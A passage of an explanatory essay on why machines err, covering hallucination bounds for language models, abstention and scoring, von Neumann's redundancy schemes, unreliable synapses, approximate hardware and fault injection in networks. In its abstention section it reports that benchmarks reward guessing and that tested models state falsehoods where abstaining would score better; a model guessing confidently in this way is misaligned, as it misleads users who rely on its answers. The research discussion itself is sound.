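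To estimate how many facts a model has not seen, Kalai and colleagues borrow another idea of Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 8 of them are the only one of their species on the list. Turing would estimate that the next bird has about an 8 per cent chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised the dates it saw once, but the researchers use the number of those dates to estimate how many others it never saw. This result assumes that the facts have no pattern, that the training text is large and that the model is calibrated. National capitals appear many times, so the bound for them is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

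Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved a simpler version that left out users' questions and the option of abstaining. *Innovation* (2026) needs fewer assumptions. If true statements are rare among the possible ones and nothing distinguishes the unseen true ones from false ones, a model states falsehoods roughly in proportion to how often it goes beyond its training data. The newer bound rules out eliminating the problem with more text for facts of this kind. The 2023 bound had left open that possibility, because under the same assumptions it became uninformative once the training text was large enough.

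These results weaken the argument that AI systems err because they inherit human error, but inheritance is still a reason for caution. A base model would invent birthdays even if every person it learned from had been right. Real training text also contains human mistakes, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further. Proving that a model would err without those mistakes doesn't show that their effect is small.

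### Consistency and trust

The bounds on base models concern facts that a system cannot know. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) claim that a machine can be guaranteed to fail even on problems that another machine solves perfectly. In their main example, two treatments deliver doses of a₁ and a₂ per second, and the task is to give a patient a total dose of 1 in the shortest total time. If a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the answer is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds.

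If a list describes each of these problems in exactly one way, some specialised program answers the whole list correctly. But a number can be described in many ways, and one half, for example, can also be given as a computer program that prints closer and closer approximations to it. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a machine that accepts every such description and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has.

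A simplified version shows how such a trap could work. Let a₂ be exactly 1/2, and let a₁ be described by a program that prints approximations equal to 0.5 while it runs a copy of the answering machine on this same question. Once the copy recommends a schedule, the program moves a₁ slightly up or down, within the margin allowed by its earlier approximations, so that a different schedule becomes the best. The machine gives the same recommendation as its copy, so it is wrong. In the full theorem, the machine fails on some question that is at most about 3,300 characters longer than its own program.

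Bastounis and colleagues conclude that human-like intelligence brings human-like fallibility, because people also answer equivalent questions consistently. This goes beyond what the theorem supports. The theorem requires a machine that always answers and accepts questions of any length. They defend the requirement about length by noting that a person with a scroll bar could find the last digit of a string of any length. But working out what a long program computes is much harder than scrolling to the end of a string, and people would fail at it too. A machine could therefore match people on every ordinary rewording and never be given the questions on which it is certain to fail. In the simplified version, the wrong schedule would also take the patient almost no extra time.

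Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define the properties strictly:

- An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may abstain.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A human-level reasoner has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

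The proof uses a program closely related to Contrary. This program queries the system about whether the program itself always stops, then runs forever if the system answers yes and stops otherwise. An accurate system can't answer yes, because the program would then run forever. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove that it does, but the system can never give the right answer. Training a new system to handle this program doesn't solve the problem, because someone can write another such program for the new system. A similar result holds for finite problems. For any time limit T, there is a program that won't stop within T steps, and a person who trusts the system can give a short proof of this, but the system would need nearly T steps to determine it.

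The person in this proof has an advantage only because they are assumed to trust the system, since someone who doubted its accuracy couldn't complete the argument. The theorem shows that an accurate and trusted system must leave some questions unanswered, which is a much milder failing than being wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as worst-case and accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

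### Declining to answer

The claim that every intelligent system must err is therefore too strong. It holds for a system that always answers open questions, but a system can avoid error by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, provided the database is correct. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that there is a safe program for their treatment problems. Within a given time limit, it either gives a correct answer with an explanation or responds "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem in the collection that has a single right answer.

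A program that abstains on every question is never wrong, but it is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines how many yes-or-no questions a program can be guaranteed to answer correctly if it is allowed to abstain. It applies a known theorem that no program that always responds can answer yes to every arithmetic statement provable from the usual axioms and no to every statement they refute, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program that searched through proofs one by one would eventually settle every provable or refutable statement, but it would run forever on the others, and its user would never know whether to keep waiting. The limit does not apply in some narrower fields, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a known procedure settles every question.

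Today's language models abstain less than they should, partly because their developers reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The researchers propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and one with an 80 per cent chance has an expected score of 0.2.

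In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to make models abstain. They put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

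| Model | Right, without and with the comparison | Wrong, without and with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The comparison removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but a developer who judged it only by the share of right answers would have rejected it. The models were also poor at deciding on their own when to abstain. Without the comparison, all four scored below zero when the instructions set the penalty for a mistake at 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

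*Incentives or Ontology* (2025) argues that better scoring can't solve the problem. According to the paper, a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing, and it produces "I don't know" only where the context resembles training text that contained that phrase. The comparison results count against the strong form of this claim, because disagreement between a model's two answers was a useful sign that it didn't know. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found signals of uncertainty in models' internal activity. But the signals are imperfect, and the comparison would miss a falsehood that a model repeats every time.

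A system can also avoid mistakes by working only where something else can check its answers, as a proof checker does in mathematics. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) analyses a robot planner that proposes plans until a checker accepts one or the planner runs out of tries. The checker's false-positive rate is the chance that it accepts a bad plan. The chance of ending up with an invalid plan is at most this rate multiplied by the number of tries. With 20 tries and a rate of one in a thousand, that is at most 2 per cent, however bad the planner is. But the false-positive rate has to hold for every bad plan the planner might propose. If the checker is right about typical plans but always accepts one particular bad plan, the guarantee fails, because the planner may keep proposing that plan.

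### How often a fallible machine fails

A proof that a system must sometimes be wrong is compatible with one mistake in a trillion answers. Imamura points out that results from the theory of computation give no estimate of how often deployed systems hallucinate. The bound on base models does give a number, but it varies with the subject and the training text. The bound also applies before the later stages of training, which can break the calibration it relies on. Reliability in the engineering sense does not require perfection. Turing's view is a good answer to somebody who rejects brain-like machines because they are fallible, but it does not address the objection that a particular machine fails too often.

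Models that answer the same share of questions correctly can differ greatly in how often they are wrong. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, found that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Llama abstained more often and hallucinated on 30 per cent, while Gemma hallucinated on almost 59 per cent. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions, which reduces false answers but leaves users to look elsewhere.

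## The case that tolerance of error makes machines more dependable

A machine can be dependable even if its parts make errors, provided its design compensates for them. The brain seems to work this way. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, says that people lose thousands of neurons a day and that dying neurons often send out impulses unrelated to their input. Most people still walk, talk and recognise their friends for decades. Some engineers conclude that they should expect parts to fail and arrange them so that the whole still works. On this view, resembling the brain is a reason to trust a machine, at least if the resemblance is in its structure or hardware.

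John von Neumann gave this view its classic mathematical form in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). He treated error as "an essential part of the process", as important to a machine's design as its correct logic, and asked how reliable a machine could be if every part sometimes failed.

### Majority votes among unreliable parts

Von Neumann modelled a machine as a network of simple parts, each of which either sends a pulse or stays silent. At each step, every part has the same small probability, e, of doing the wrong thing, whatever the other parts do. A part that fails at one step may work at the next.

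Without correction, such a machine gradually loses its memory. Suppose a loop stores one bit by passing a pulse round and round, and let p be the probability that it holds the right value. After one more step, the probability is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The second term is there because a new fault can undo an old one. If the loop starts with the right value, the probability that it holds that value after s steps is ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ˢ. With e = 1 per cent, that is 91 per cent after 10 steps, 57 per cent after 100 and barely above 50 per cent after 500, when reading the memory is almost no better than tossing a coin. Von Neumann stressed that the result is irrelevant rather than incorrect. A memory that was always wrong would still be useful, because an engineer could reverse its answers.

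His first remedy was to run three copies of a machine on the same input and pass their outputs to a voter, a part that reports what the majority says. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. Then at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3h² − 2h³. The voter can fail too, with probability e, so the final output is wrong in two cases: the majority is wrong and the voter works, or the majority is right and the voter fails. Adding the two probabilities gives

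output error = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³)

An engineer can repeat the process by making three copies of the whole arrangement and adding another voter. If the original machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and every voter fails 1 per cent of the time, the error falls quickly at first and then hardly at all:

| Rounds of voting | Copies of the machine | Output error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
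| 1 | 3 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 27 | 1.06% |
| No limit | No limit | 1.03% |

The output can't be more reliable than the last part it passes through. Even if every copy were always right, the final voter would still give the wrong output 1 per cent of the time.

Voting stops working if the voters fail one time in six. Suppose the copies are only slightly better than a coin toss, with an error rate of 49 per cent. A perfect voter would raise this advantage of one percentage point to 1.5 points. But a voter that fails with probability e multiplies any advantage by 1 − 2e, because its faults turn right answers into wrong ones. When e is 1/6, this factor is 2/3, which cancels the gain, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. Copies with a larger advantage do no better, because even a perfect vote multiplies a large advantage by less than 1.5. If the voters fail more often than one time in six, every round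 brings the output closer to a coin toss.

A real machine is harder to protect than a set of copies. Most of its parts combine different messages, so they can't correct a wrong input by majority vote, and errors add up from one step to the next. Von Neumann showed how to stop this buildup by placing voters throughout a network. His proof required parts that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time, and the number of parts roughly tripled with each further step in the calculation. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts, a factor he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

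### Bundles of lines

Von Neumann's better solution was to send every message along a bundle of many lines instead of one. The message is "yes" if at least 93 per cent of the lines carry a pulse and "no" if at most 7 per cent do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Because the result of a calculation is the state of a whole bundle, no single part can spoil it, and the last voter's own errors no longer limit the machine's reliability.

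Computing with bundles makes small errors grow. Suppose three five-line bundles feed five majority voters, and each voter receives one line from every bundle. Two bundles should mean "yes", but each has one silent line, in a different position. The third means "no", so all its lines are silent. Only three of the five voters then receive two pulses, so the output bundle has two wrong lines, up from one in each "yes" bundle. A few more steps like this would make the message unreadable.

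Von Neumann therefore followed each computing stage with a restoring stage, which pushes a bundle back towards having all its lines active or none. It copies the lines, shuffles the copies, and feeds them in threes to majority voters. If a fraction a of the lines carry pulses, about 3a² − 2a³ of the voters send a pulse. With perfect voters, a bundle that is 80 per cent active becomes 90 per cent active after one restoring stage, 97 per cent after two and 99.7 per cent after three. A bundle that is 20 per cent active falls towards zero in the same way. The shuffling is needed because copies of the same line share its error, so a vote among them could not correct it.

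For his numerical estimates, he used parts that send a pulse unless both of their inputs do, since engineers can build any logical function out of these. If such parts fail more than about 1.07 per cent of the time, no bundle is large enough to make the machine reliable. For parts that fail 0.5 per cent of the time, he calculated the probability that one operation on a bundle malfunctions. The editor of a 2010 edition found that a formula printed with the table was wrong and recalculated the figures, which came out somewhat higher:

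| Lines in each bundle | Malfunction probability, von Neumann | Malfunction probability, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 in 100 | 3.0 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 3.7 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 in a million | 6.1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1.6 in ten billion | 2.9 in ten billion |

The correction makes little practical difference, because a few hundred more lines would make up for it. The probability of a malfunction falls so steeply because the typical number of faulty lines grows in proportion to the bundle's size, while the random scatter around that number grows only as the square root of the size. A malfunction requires a deviation of about two standard deviations in a bundle of 1,000 lines, but about six in a bundle of 10,000.

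Von Neumann applied the method to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, the computer could have only one malfunction in about 14 trillion tube operations, which required bundles of about 14,000 lines. Bundles of 17,500 lines would make it 1,600 times more reliable. But the method uses three tubes per line in place of each original tube, so even with 14,000 lines the computer would have needed about 105 million tubes. He called this impractical with the technology of the time.

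The physicist Murray Gell-Mann had worked with Keith Brueckner on majority voting before the lectures. In Web of Stories' *Trying to make a reliable computer out of unreliable parts*, he recalls that they were thinking of very unreliable vacuum tubes. Extremely reliable transistors soon replaced the tubes, and the practical motive for majority voting disappeared.

Von Neumann thought that nature might be able to use bundles of lines too large to be practical for engineers. He assumed that a brain has 10¹³ basic parts, that each acts ten times a second, and that serious errors should be about 10,000 years apart, since people don't ordinarily observe them. This called for bundles of about 28,000 lines. His guesses were rough, but they have little effect on the size of the bundles. If serious errors could occur every six months instead, the bundles would still need about 23,000 lines.

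### What the construction assumes

The calculation shows that a brain made of unreliable parts can be reliable, but not that real brains use this method. Von Neumann warned against confusing a living system with a model of it. He pointed out that nerves seem to transmit quantities by how often they fire, rather than by a simple yes or no, and that the brain's chains of operations are much shorter than a computer's.

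According to McCulloch, von Neumann was unhappy with his result because, to get acceptable reliability, he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains, and far too many of them at each stage. McCulloch blamed this partly on giving each neuron only two inputs, one from each of two bundles, so that a single wrong line could make it err. A neuron that receives every line in both bundles can still work correctly when a few are wrong. McCulloch reports that with this change, Leo Verbeek needed only 10 neurons at each stage instead of 5,000 to achieve about one error in a million operations, using neurons with the same failure rate of one in 200.

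Even this method wastes capacity, because all ten neurons do the same job. McCulloch compares it to repeating a message over a noisy telephone line, although a good code would protect the message with less repetition. Jack Cowan and Shmuel Winograd applied such codes to computation. In their networks, each neuron takes part in many functions, so nobody can say what any one neuron is for, and the network needs many more connections. Errors in the neurons that drive the muscles still limit reliability, because no later stage can correct them.

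The assumption that parts fail independently matters even more than the number of parts. Suppose a machine has bundles of 10,000 lines, and a dip in the power supply disables a whole bundle once in a million operations. The machine then malfunctions at least that often, which is about 6,000 times the rate in von Neumann's table, and adding lines doesn't help. Von Neumann acknowledged that real faults depend on each other and on the state of the network, and that failure rates differ between neurons and change over time, but he did not try to calculate the effects. Copies of a trained AI model share much more than a power supply, because they have also learned the same mistakes.

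Some designs can withstand a disturbance that affects every part at once. McCulloch, in *The Stability of Biological Systems* (1957), recalls that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey or three cups of coffee, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. McCulloch's answer was a kind of circuit in which the changes cancel out. A simple example has three neurons and should respond only when inputs A and B are both on:

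- The "both" neuron fires if A and B are both on.
- The "neither" neuron fires if both are off.
- The output neuron fires if it receives excitation from "both" and no inhibition from "neither".

If coffee lowers every threshold, the "both" neuron starts to fire when even one input is on, and the "neither" neuron fires unless both are on. When only A is on, the two neurons fire and their effects cancel, so the output neuron correctly stays silent. When A and B are both on, only the "both" neuron fires, and the output neuron responds as before. The circuit still computes the same function, even though two of its neurons have changed what they compute. McCulloch estimated that about one in sixteen random groups of three neurons has this kind of stability. It works only for limited changes in the same direction, so the circuit may still fail after a stroke.

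Von Neumann's bundles also require an intricate pattern of connections, which he had to assume was free from errors, as Gács (1986) points out in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*. The pattern doesn't fit into three-dimensional space with wires of fixed length, and longer wires are more likely to fail. Gács designed a row of identical cells, each connected only to its neighbours, that repairs its own organisation while it computes. His proof shows that reliable computation doesn't depend on perfect wiring, but the design is very complicated and works only if the failure rate is low enough.

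### How often synapses fail

Von Neumann's parts could fail at most about one time in a hundred, and some parts of the brain fail far more often. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the synapse may release a packet of chemical transmitter or do nothing. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020) puts the probability of release in the brain between 0.2 and 0.8, with measurements in living animals towards the low end. The effect of each packet also varies.

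However, a message can still get through when one release fails, because one neuron often contacts another at several places and some synapses have many release sites. The junctions between nerves and muscles are very reliable even though their individual sites are not. If 20 sites each released transmitter half the time, independently of the others, all 20 would fail together only about once in a million impulses. This is the kind of redundancy von Neumann had in mind, though there is much less of it than in his calculations.

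Measurements of whole connections between neurons therefore give much lower failure rates, which also differ between brain regions. *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors as a synaptic correlate* (2026) compared connections between large neurons in the same layer of two areas of the cortex. The typical failure rate was close to zero in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. It was 16 per cent in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and other complex tasks, and the connections there were also weaker. *Layer Specific Development of Neocortical Pyramidal to Fast Spiking Cell Synapses* found a median failure rate of 5 to 6 per cent for another type of connection in young rats. In the younger of these rats, the rate for individual pairs of neurons ranged from 0 to 22 per cent.

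Connections between human neurons may be more redundant than those in rats. For one type of human connection, *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026) reports about six release sites in each active zone, the part of a synapse that releases transmitter, compared with about 1.6 in rats. If each site released transmitter half the time, a zone with six sites would release nothing on 1.6 per cent of impulses, and a zone with two sites would release nothing on 25 per cent.

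The failures may also occur mostly where they do little harm. According to *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network*, strong and medium connections in the cortex are very reliable, while the weakest can fail almost every time. Removing these failures from the simulated cortex did not change its resistance to noise. So the brain has many unreliable parts, but it seems to depend much more on some connections than on others.

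### Unreliability that saves energy

Evolution has produced nearly perfect synapses in some places, so the failure of so many others is puzzling. Random noise can occasionally help a neuron fire when a signal is slightly too weak to reach the threshold. But Rusakov and colleagues show that lowering the threshold works better, so noise would not help a neuron with a well-adjusted threshold convey more information. They add that learning constantly changes the brain's connections, so thresholds may never be perfectly adjusted.

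A more general explanation for unreliable synapses is that they save energy. A neuron may have about a thousand inputs but only one output, and it seldom fires more than 100 times a second, so it cannot pass on most of what it receives. Making every synapse reliable would use energy to deliver information that the neuron then discards. William Levy and Robert Baxter calculated the probability of transmitter release that conveys the most information per release. Rusakov and colleagues report that, for realistic firing rates, this probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the same range as in living brains.

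Whether a low release probability makes a synapse more energy-efficient depends on which neurons' energy use is counted. *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration* discusses a study by Lu and colleagues in which synapses with a high release probability were more efficient, but that study counted only the energy used by the sending neuron. The receiving neuron uses far more because it has to pump out the charged particles that flow in after each release. When its energy use is included, a low release probability is more efficient.

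Experiments suggest that synapses use energy economically. In *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, Harris, Engl and colleagues (2019) studied connections that carry visual signals to the cortex in slices of rat brain. They used electronics to make the connections stronger or weaker and measured how much information got through. Stronger connections transmitted more information, but the amount per unit of energy was highest at the natural strength. In *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, Stone (2026) reports from this group's data that a connection was 62 per cent as efficient as normal at half its natural strength, and 35 per cent as efficient at 12 times its natural strength.

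These experiments are good evidence that natural selection favours saving energy over transmitting as much information as possible. They are weaker evidence about failures, because Harris and colleagues varied the strength of the connections rather than how often they failed, and their simulated synapses never failed.

*Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (Schug, Benzing and Steger, 2021) tested whether connection failures save energy in a whole network. It compared three versions of an artificial network trained to recognise handwritten digits. In the first, every connection worked every time. In the second, all connections failed at random with the same fixed probability. In the third, training also adjusted the failure rate of each connection. Connections that needed large corrections became more reliable, and the rest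 became less so.

The network with adjustable failure rates extracted the most information per unit of energy, followed by the network that never failed and then the one with fixed random failures. Unreliability therefore saved energy only when it was concentrated in the less important connections. When Schug and colleagues removed the least reliable connections first, the network kept more of its accuracy than when they removed connections at random.

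The energy estimate in this experiment was rough, based on the average strength of the connections. In comments on Sciety, a reviewer called it far-fetched to link biological energy use to a machine-learning task. Schug and colleagues replied that they had chosen simple models to isolate the effect of failures. This is a fair defence of the comparison between the three networks, but the experiment can't show how much energy failures save in a brain.

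*Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* (Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much energy a synapse needs to signal reliably, based on four biological processes that include pumping out calcium and transporting packets of transmitter. Halving the random variation in a synapse's signal raises the energy needed for calcium pumping by about 40 per cent and quadruples the energy needed for transport. When artificial networks were trained with a penalty for this energy use, accuracy fell as the noise increased. But for the same energy, networks were considerably more accurate if each connection could have its own noise level than if all had to share one.

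So tolerating error has a drawback even in networks that do it well. Unreliable synapses are evidence that a brain can work despite some noise, but not that noise makes it more accurate. Saving energy can still make a machine more dependable, because an engineer with a fixed amount of energy can use what is saved on the unimportant parts to protect the important ones.

### Chips that accept errors

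Approximate computing applies this idea to ordinary digital chips. The energy a chip uses each time it switches a bit is roughly proportional to the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage by 20 per cent saves about 36 per cent of that energy. But if the voltage is too low, some circuits don't finish switching in time and produce wrong bits. The harm depends on which bits are wrong. In an 8-bit number that should be 200, an error in the last bit gives 201, while an error in the first gives 72. A designer can therefore keep the leading bits at full voltage and accept occasional errors in the last ones.

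Storing numbers less exactly also saves energy. An 8-bit weight uses a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, so the chip has less data to move. If the weight's 256 possible values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, rounding changes it by at most about 0.004. The rounding error is the same on every run, though, so averaging repeated runs will not remove it.

Analog chips depart further from ordinary computers, because they represent numbers as physical quantities that can vary continuously. A device can store a weight as its conductance, the ease with which current flows through it. When the input is applied as a voltage, the current through the device equals the voltage times the conductance, which is the input times the weight. Currents that flow into a shared wire add up. For example, 0.5 volts across 2 microsiemens and 0.2 volts across 5 microsiemens each produce 1 microamp, and the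 wire carries 2 microamps. This total is the weighted sum that an artificial neuron computes, and the chip produces it without moving the weights out of memory.

Analog hardware saves the most energy when a rough answer is enough. Averaging four noisy currents halves the random error but uses four times the energy, so each additional correct decimal digit takes a hundred times the energy. A digital chip needs only three or four more bits for each additional digit. Analog hardware is therefore better suited to a neural network that needs two digits of precision than to accounting that needs ten.

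The devices in neuromorphic hardware differ from one another, and their conductance can drift. Designers have long tried to compensate for this through learning. *Synaptic Plasticity for Neuromorphic Systems*, a 2016 editorial, describes a model by Bill and Legenstein that learned to recognise handwritten digits although its synapses were noisy and differed substantially from each other. A network designed by Qiao and colleagues learned to combine the responses of many neurons so that their individual deviations balanced out. Training can correct a fixed deviation that averaging cannot, because it adjusts the other weights to suit the faulty device. But the correction is specific to one chip, and it may stop working as the devices age. A network trained on ordinary hardware also won't necessarily survive faults that were absent from its training. Researchers test for this by deliberately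 damaging trained models.

### Arithmetic and control

Critics of noisy hardware object that it suits perception much better than arithmetic. Suppose an image classifier gives "cat" a score of 8 and "dog" a score of 5, and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The result depends only on which score is larger, so the noise changes it only by closing the gap of 3, which happens about once in 90,000 attempts. Now suppose the same hardware has to add 8 and 5 and give the answer to the nearest whole number. The answer is wrong whenever the noise in the sum exceeds 0.5 in either direction, which happens about 48 per cent of the time.

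Errors build up in long calculations. Von Neumann considered a system in which the fraction of active lines in a bundle represents a number between 0 and 1. With about 20,000 lines, each operation adds an error of about 1 per cent, and after a moderate number of operations the values are more likely to "resemble a random sampling of numbers than mathematics". He did not think this ruled out analog methods in the brain. A signal may pass through only about ten synapses between the senses and the muscles, so errors have little chance to build up. If each of ten steps adds an independent error of 1 per cent, the total is typically about 3 per cent.

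For longer calculations, he also proposed restoring the values to fixed levels along the way. Suppose every correct value is a multiple of 0.1 and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a restoring stage moves the value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 after every step, an error survives only when the noise exceeds 0.05, which happens about once in 1.7 million steps. A calculation of 1,000 steps then has about a 0.06 per cent chance of going wrong. Without restoration, the typical error after 1,000 steps would be about 0.3, which makes the result useless. The restoring stages must themselves be reliable, and each bundle can carry only eleven different values, so larger numbers need several bundles. Restoration answers the objection about arithmetic, but it in effect turns the analog machine into a digital one and gives up part of what made analog hardware cheap.

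Errors are less of a problem in control than in arithmetic if the machine can observe the results of its actions. Suppose a robot arm makes a random error of about 1 centimetre per movement. After 100 movements without checking its position, it will typically be about 10 centimetres off. If a sensor measures its distance from the target after each movement and the next movement corrects half of it, the arm stays within about 1.2 centimetres of the target on average, however long it runs. People rely on similar corrections when they walk or reach for a cup.

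This kind of feedback needs time to correct an error before it does damage, so it would not help a surgical robot that cuts an artery with a single bad movement. It also needs an accurate sensor. If the sensor reads 5 centimetres too far to the left, the arm will settle 5 centimetres from its target, and neither better motors nor a larger bundle of lines will bring it closer. The same problem arises when the false reading comes from a trained network, even if the network's hardware is working perfectly. A controller that keeps a car within centimetres of its planned path will not prevent a collision if the vision system mistakes the side of a truck for open sky.

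## Whether artificial neural networks withstand damage as brains do

Since the 1980s, researchers have commonly expected neural networks to degrade gracefully when damaged, because what a network has learned is spread over many units. This expectation is based partly on the brain's tolerance of daily cell loss. But a small injury in the wrong part of a brain can be disastrous, and some language models have similar weak points.

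### Slow cell loss and small lesions

*Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) describes neuron counts from the brains of 94 Danish people aged 18 to 93. Over that age range, the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, loses 9.5 per cent of its neurons, or about 85,000 a day. Healthy people differ by much more, from about 15 to 32 billion neurons, so some people can lose a tenth of theirs and still have more than the average person started with.

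Parkinson's disease is a more extreme case. It kills neurons that produce dopamine, which the brain needs to control movement. *Levodopa treatment* quotes a common estimate that clear signs appear only after 50 to 60 per cent of these neurons have died. *Early Degeneration of Both Dopaminergic and Serotonergic Axons* favours a figure of about 30 per cent, from studies that counted neurons in patients' brains after death and worked back to the first symptoms. Researchers dispute the reason for the delay. The surviving neurons may compensate for the loss, or people may have more dopamine than movement requires.

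Damage concentrated in one place can be much worse than the same loss spread across the brain. According to *When the central integrator disintegrates*, a single small infarct, a patch of tissue killed by a blocked blood vessel, can cause major cognitive decline if it is in the thalamus, which connects many other brain regions. *Pathology and pathogenesis of vascular cognitive impairment* puts the diameter of such infarcts at 0.5 to 15 millimetres. If the thalamus were as densely packed with neurons as the neocortex, an infarct 3 millimetres across would destroy between half a million and a million of them, about as many as the neocortex loses every week or two without anyone noticing.

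*Coma and cerebral imaging* explains that very small lesions can also cause coma if they damage both sides of the system that keeps people awake. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* adds that coma usually results from a combination of injuries within this system, not from the loss of one cluster of cells. So brains degrade gracefully when the loss is scattered, but not always when it is concentrated. A fair comparison with artificial networks has to test both kinds of damage.

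### How many failures a network can absorb

In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) worked out how many units a network can lose before its output becomes unacceptable. They distinguish two kinds of failure. A crashed unit stops sending signals, so the rest of the network receives a zero from it. A Byzantine unit (the term comes from distributed computing) may send any value.

In El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's model, the output is a weighted sum of the signals from the last layer. Suppose an error of up to 0.1 is acceptable and one unit in the last layer has a weight of 0.01. The unit normally sends a value between 0 and 1, so if it crashes, the output changes by at most 0.01. If it sends 1,000, the output changes by about 10. Giving the unit a smaller weight doesn't solve the problem, because a larger signal would do the same damage. No network can therefore tolerate even one Byzantine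 unit, meaning one that can send arbitrary values, if its signal has no limit. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out that biological synapses do limit signals, and that a network with such a limit can survive some arbitrary failures.

For crashes in a network with one layer of units, they prove that the output stays acceptable as long as

number of crashed units ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, ε′ is the error of the undamaged network, and w is the largest weight between any unit and the output. If ε is 0.10, ε′ is 0.02 and w is 0.01, the network can lose any eight units. If a single unit has a weight of 0.1, the guaranteed number drops to zero, even if all the other weights are unchanged. The network also needs spare capacity, since one built with the fewest units its task requires cannot lose any of them.

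This guarantee covers the worst case, in which the most important units fail. Random failures usually do less damage. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, compare two extreme designs. In one, the output is the average of n units that all send the same signal. In the other, the output copies a single unit. If there are 1,000 units and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing, both designs lose 0.1 per cent of their output on average, so an engineer who measured only the average loss would rate them equally reliable. But the first nearly always loses a few tenths of a per cent at most, while the second loses nothing 999 times out of 1,000 and its entire output the other time.

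A trained network may lie anywhere between these extremes. Checking every combination of failures is impossible in practice, since even 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that calculating the average error, even approximately, is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large network. Researchers therefore usually inject faults at random and record what happens.

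### What one wrong bit does

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights while the models worked on 13 sets of tasks. In each trial they flipped a single bit, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate result, and they ran ten trials per question for each type of fault. The largest average loss on multiple-choice questions was about 4 percentage points, from 83.7 to 79.5 per cent on a reading test. On tasks that required a longer answer, the largest was 5 points, from 42.4 to 37.4 per cent on a programming test. Most other faults did less harm. Every trial included a fault, so the results do not measure how often faults would occur in a working machine.

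The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on which bit it changes. In the 16-bit format that Huang and colleagues mainly used, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the leading exponent bit gives 32,768. On the reading test, flipping the leading exponent bit reduced one model's accuracy to 63 per cent, while flips in other positions left it at 80 per cent or more.

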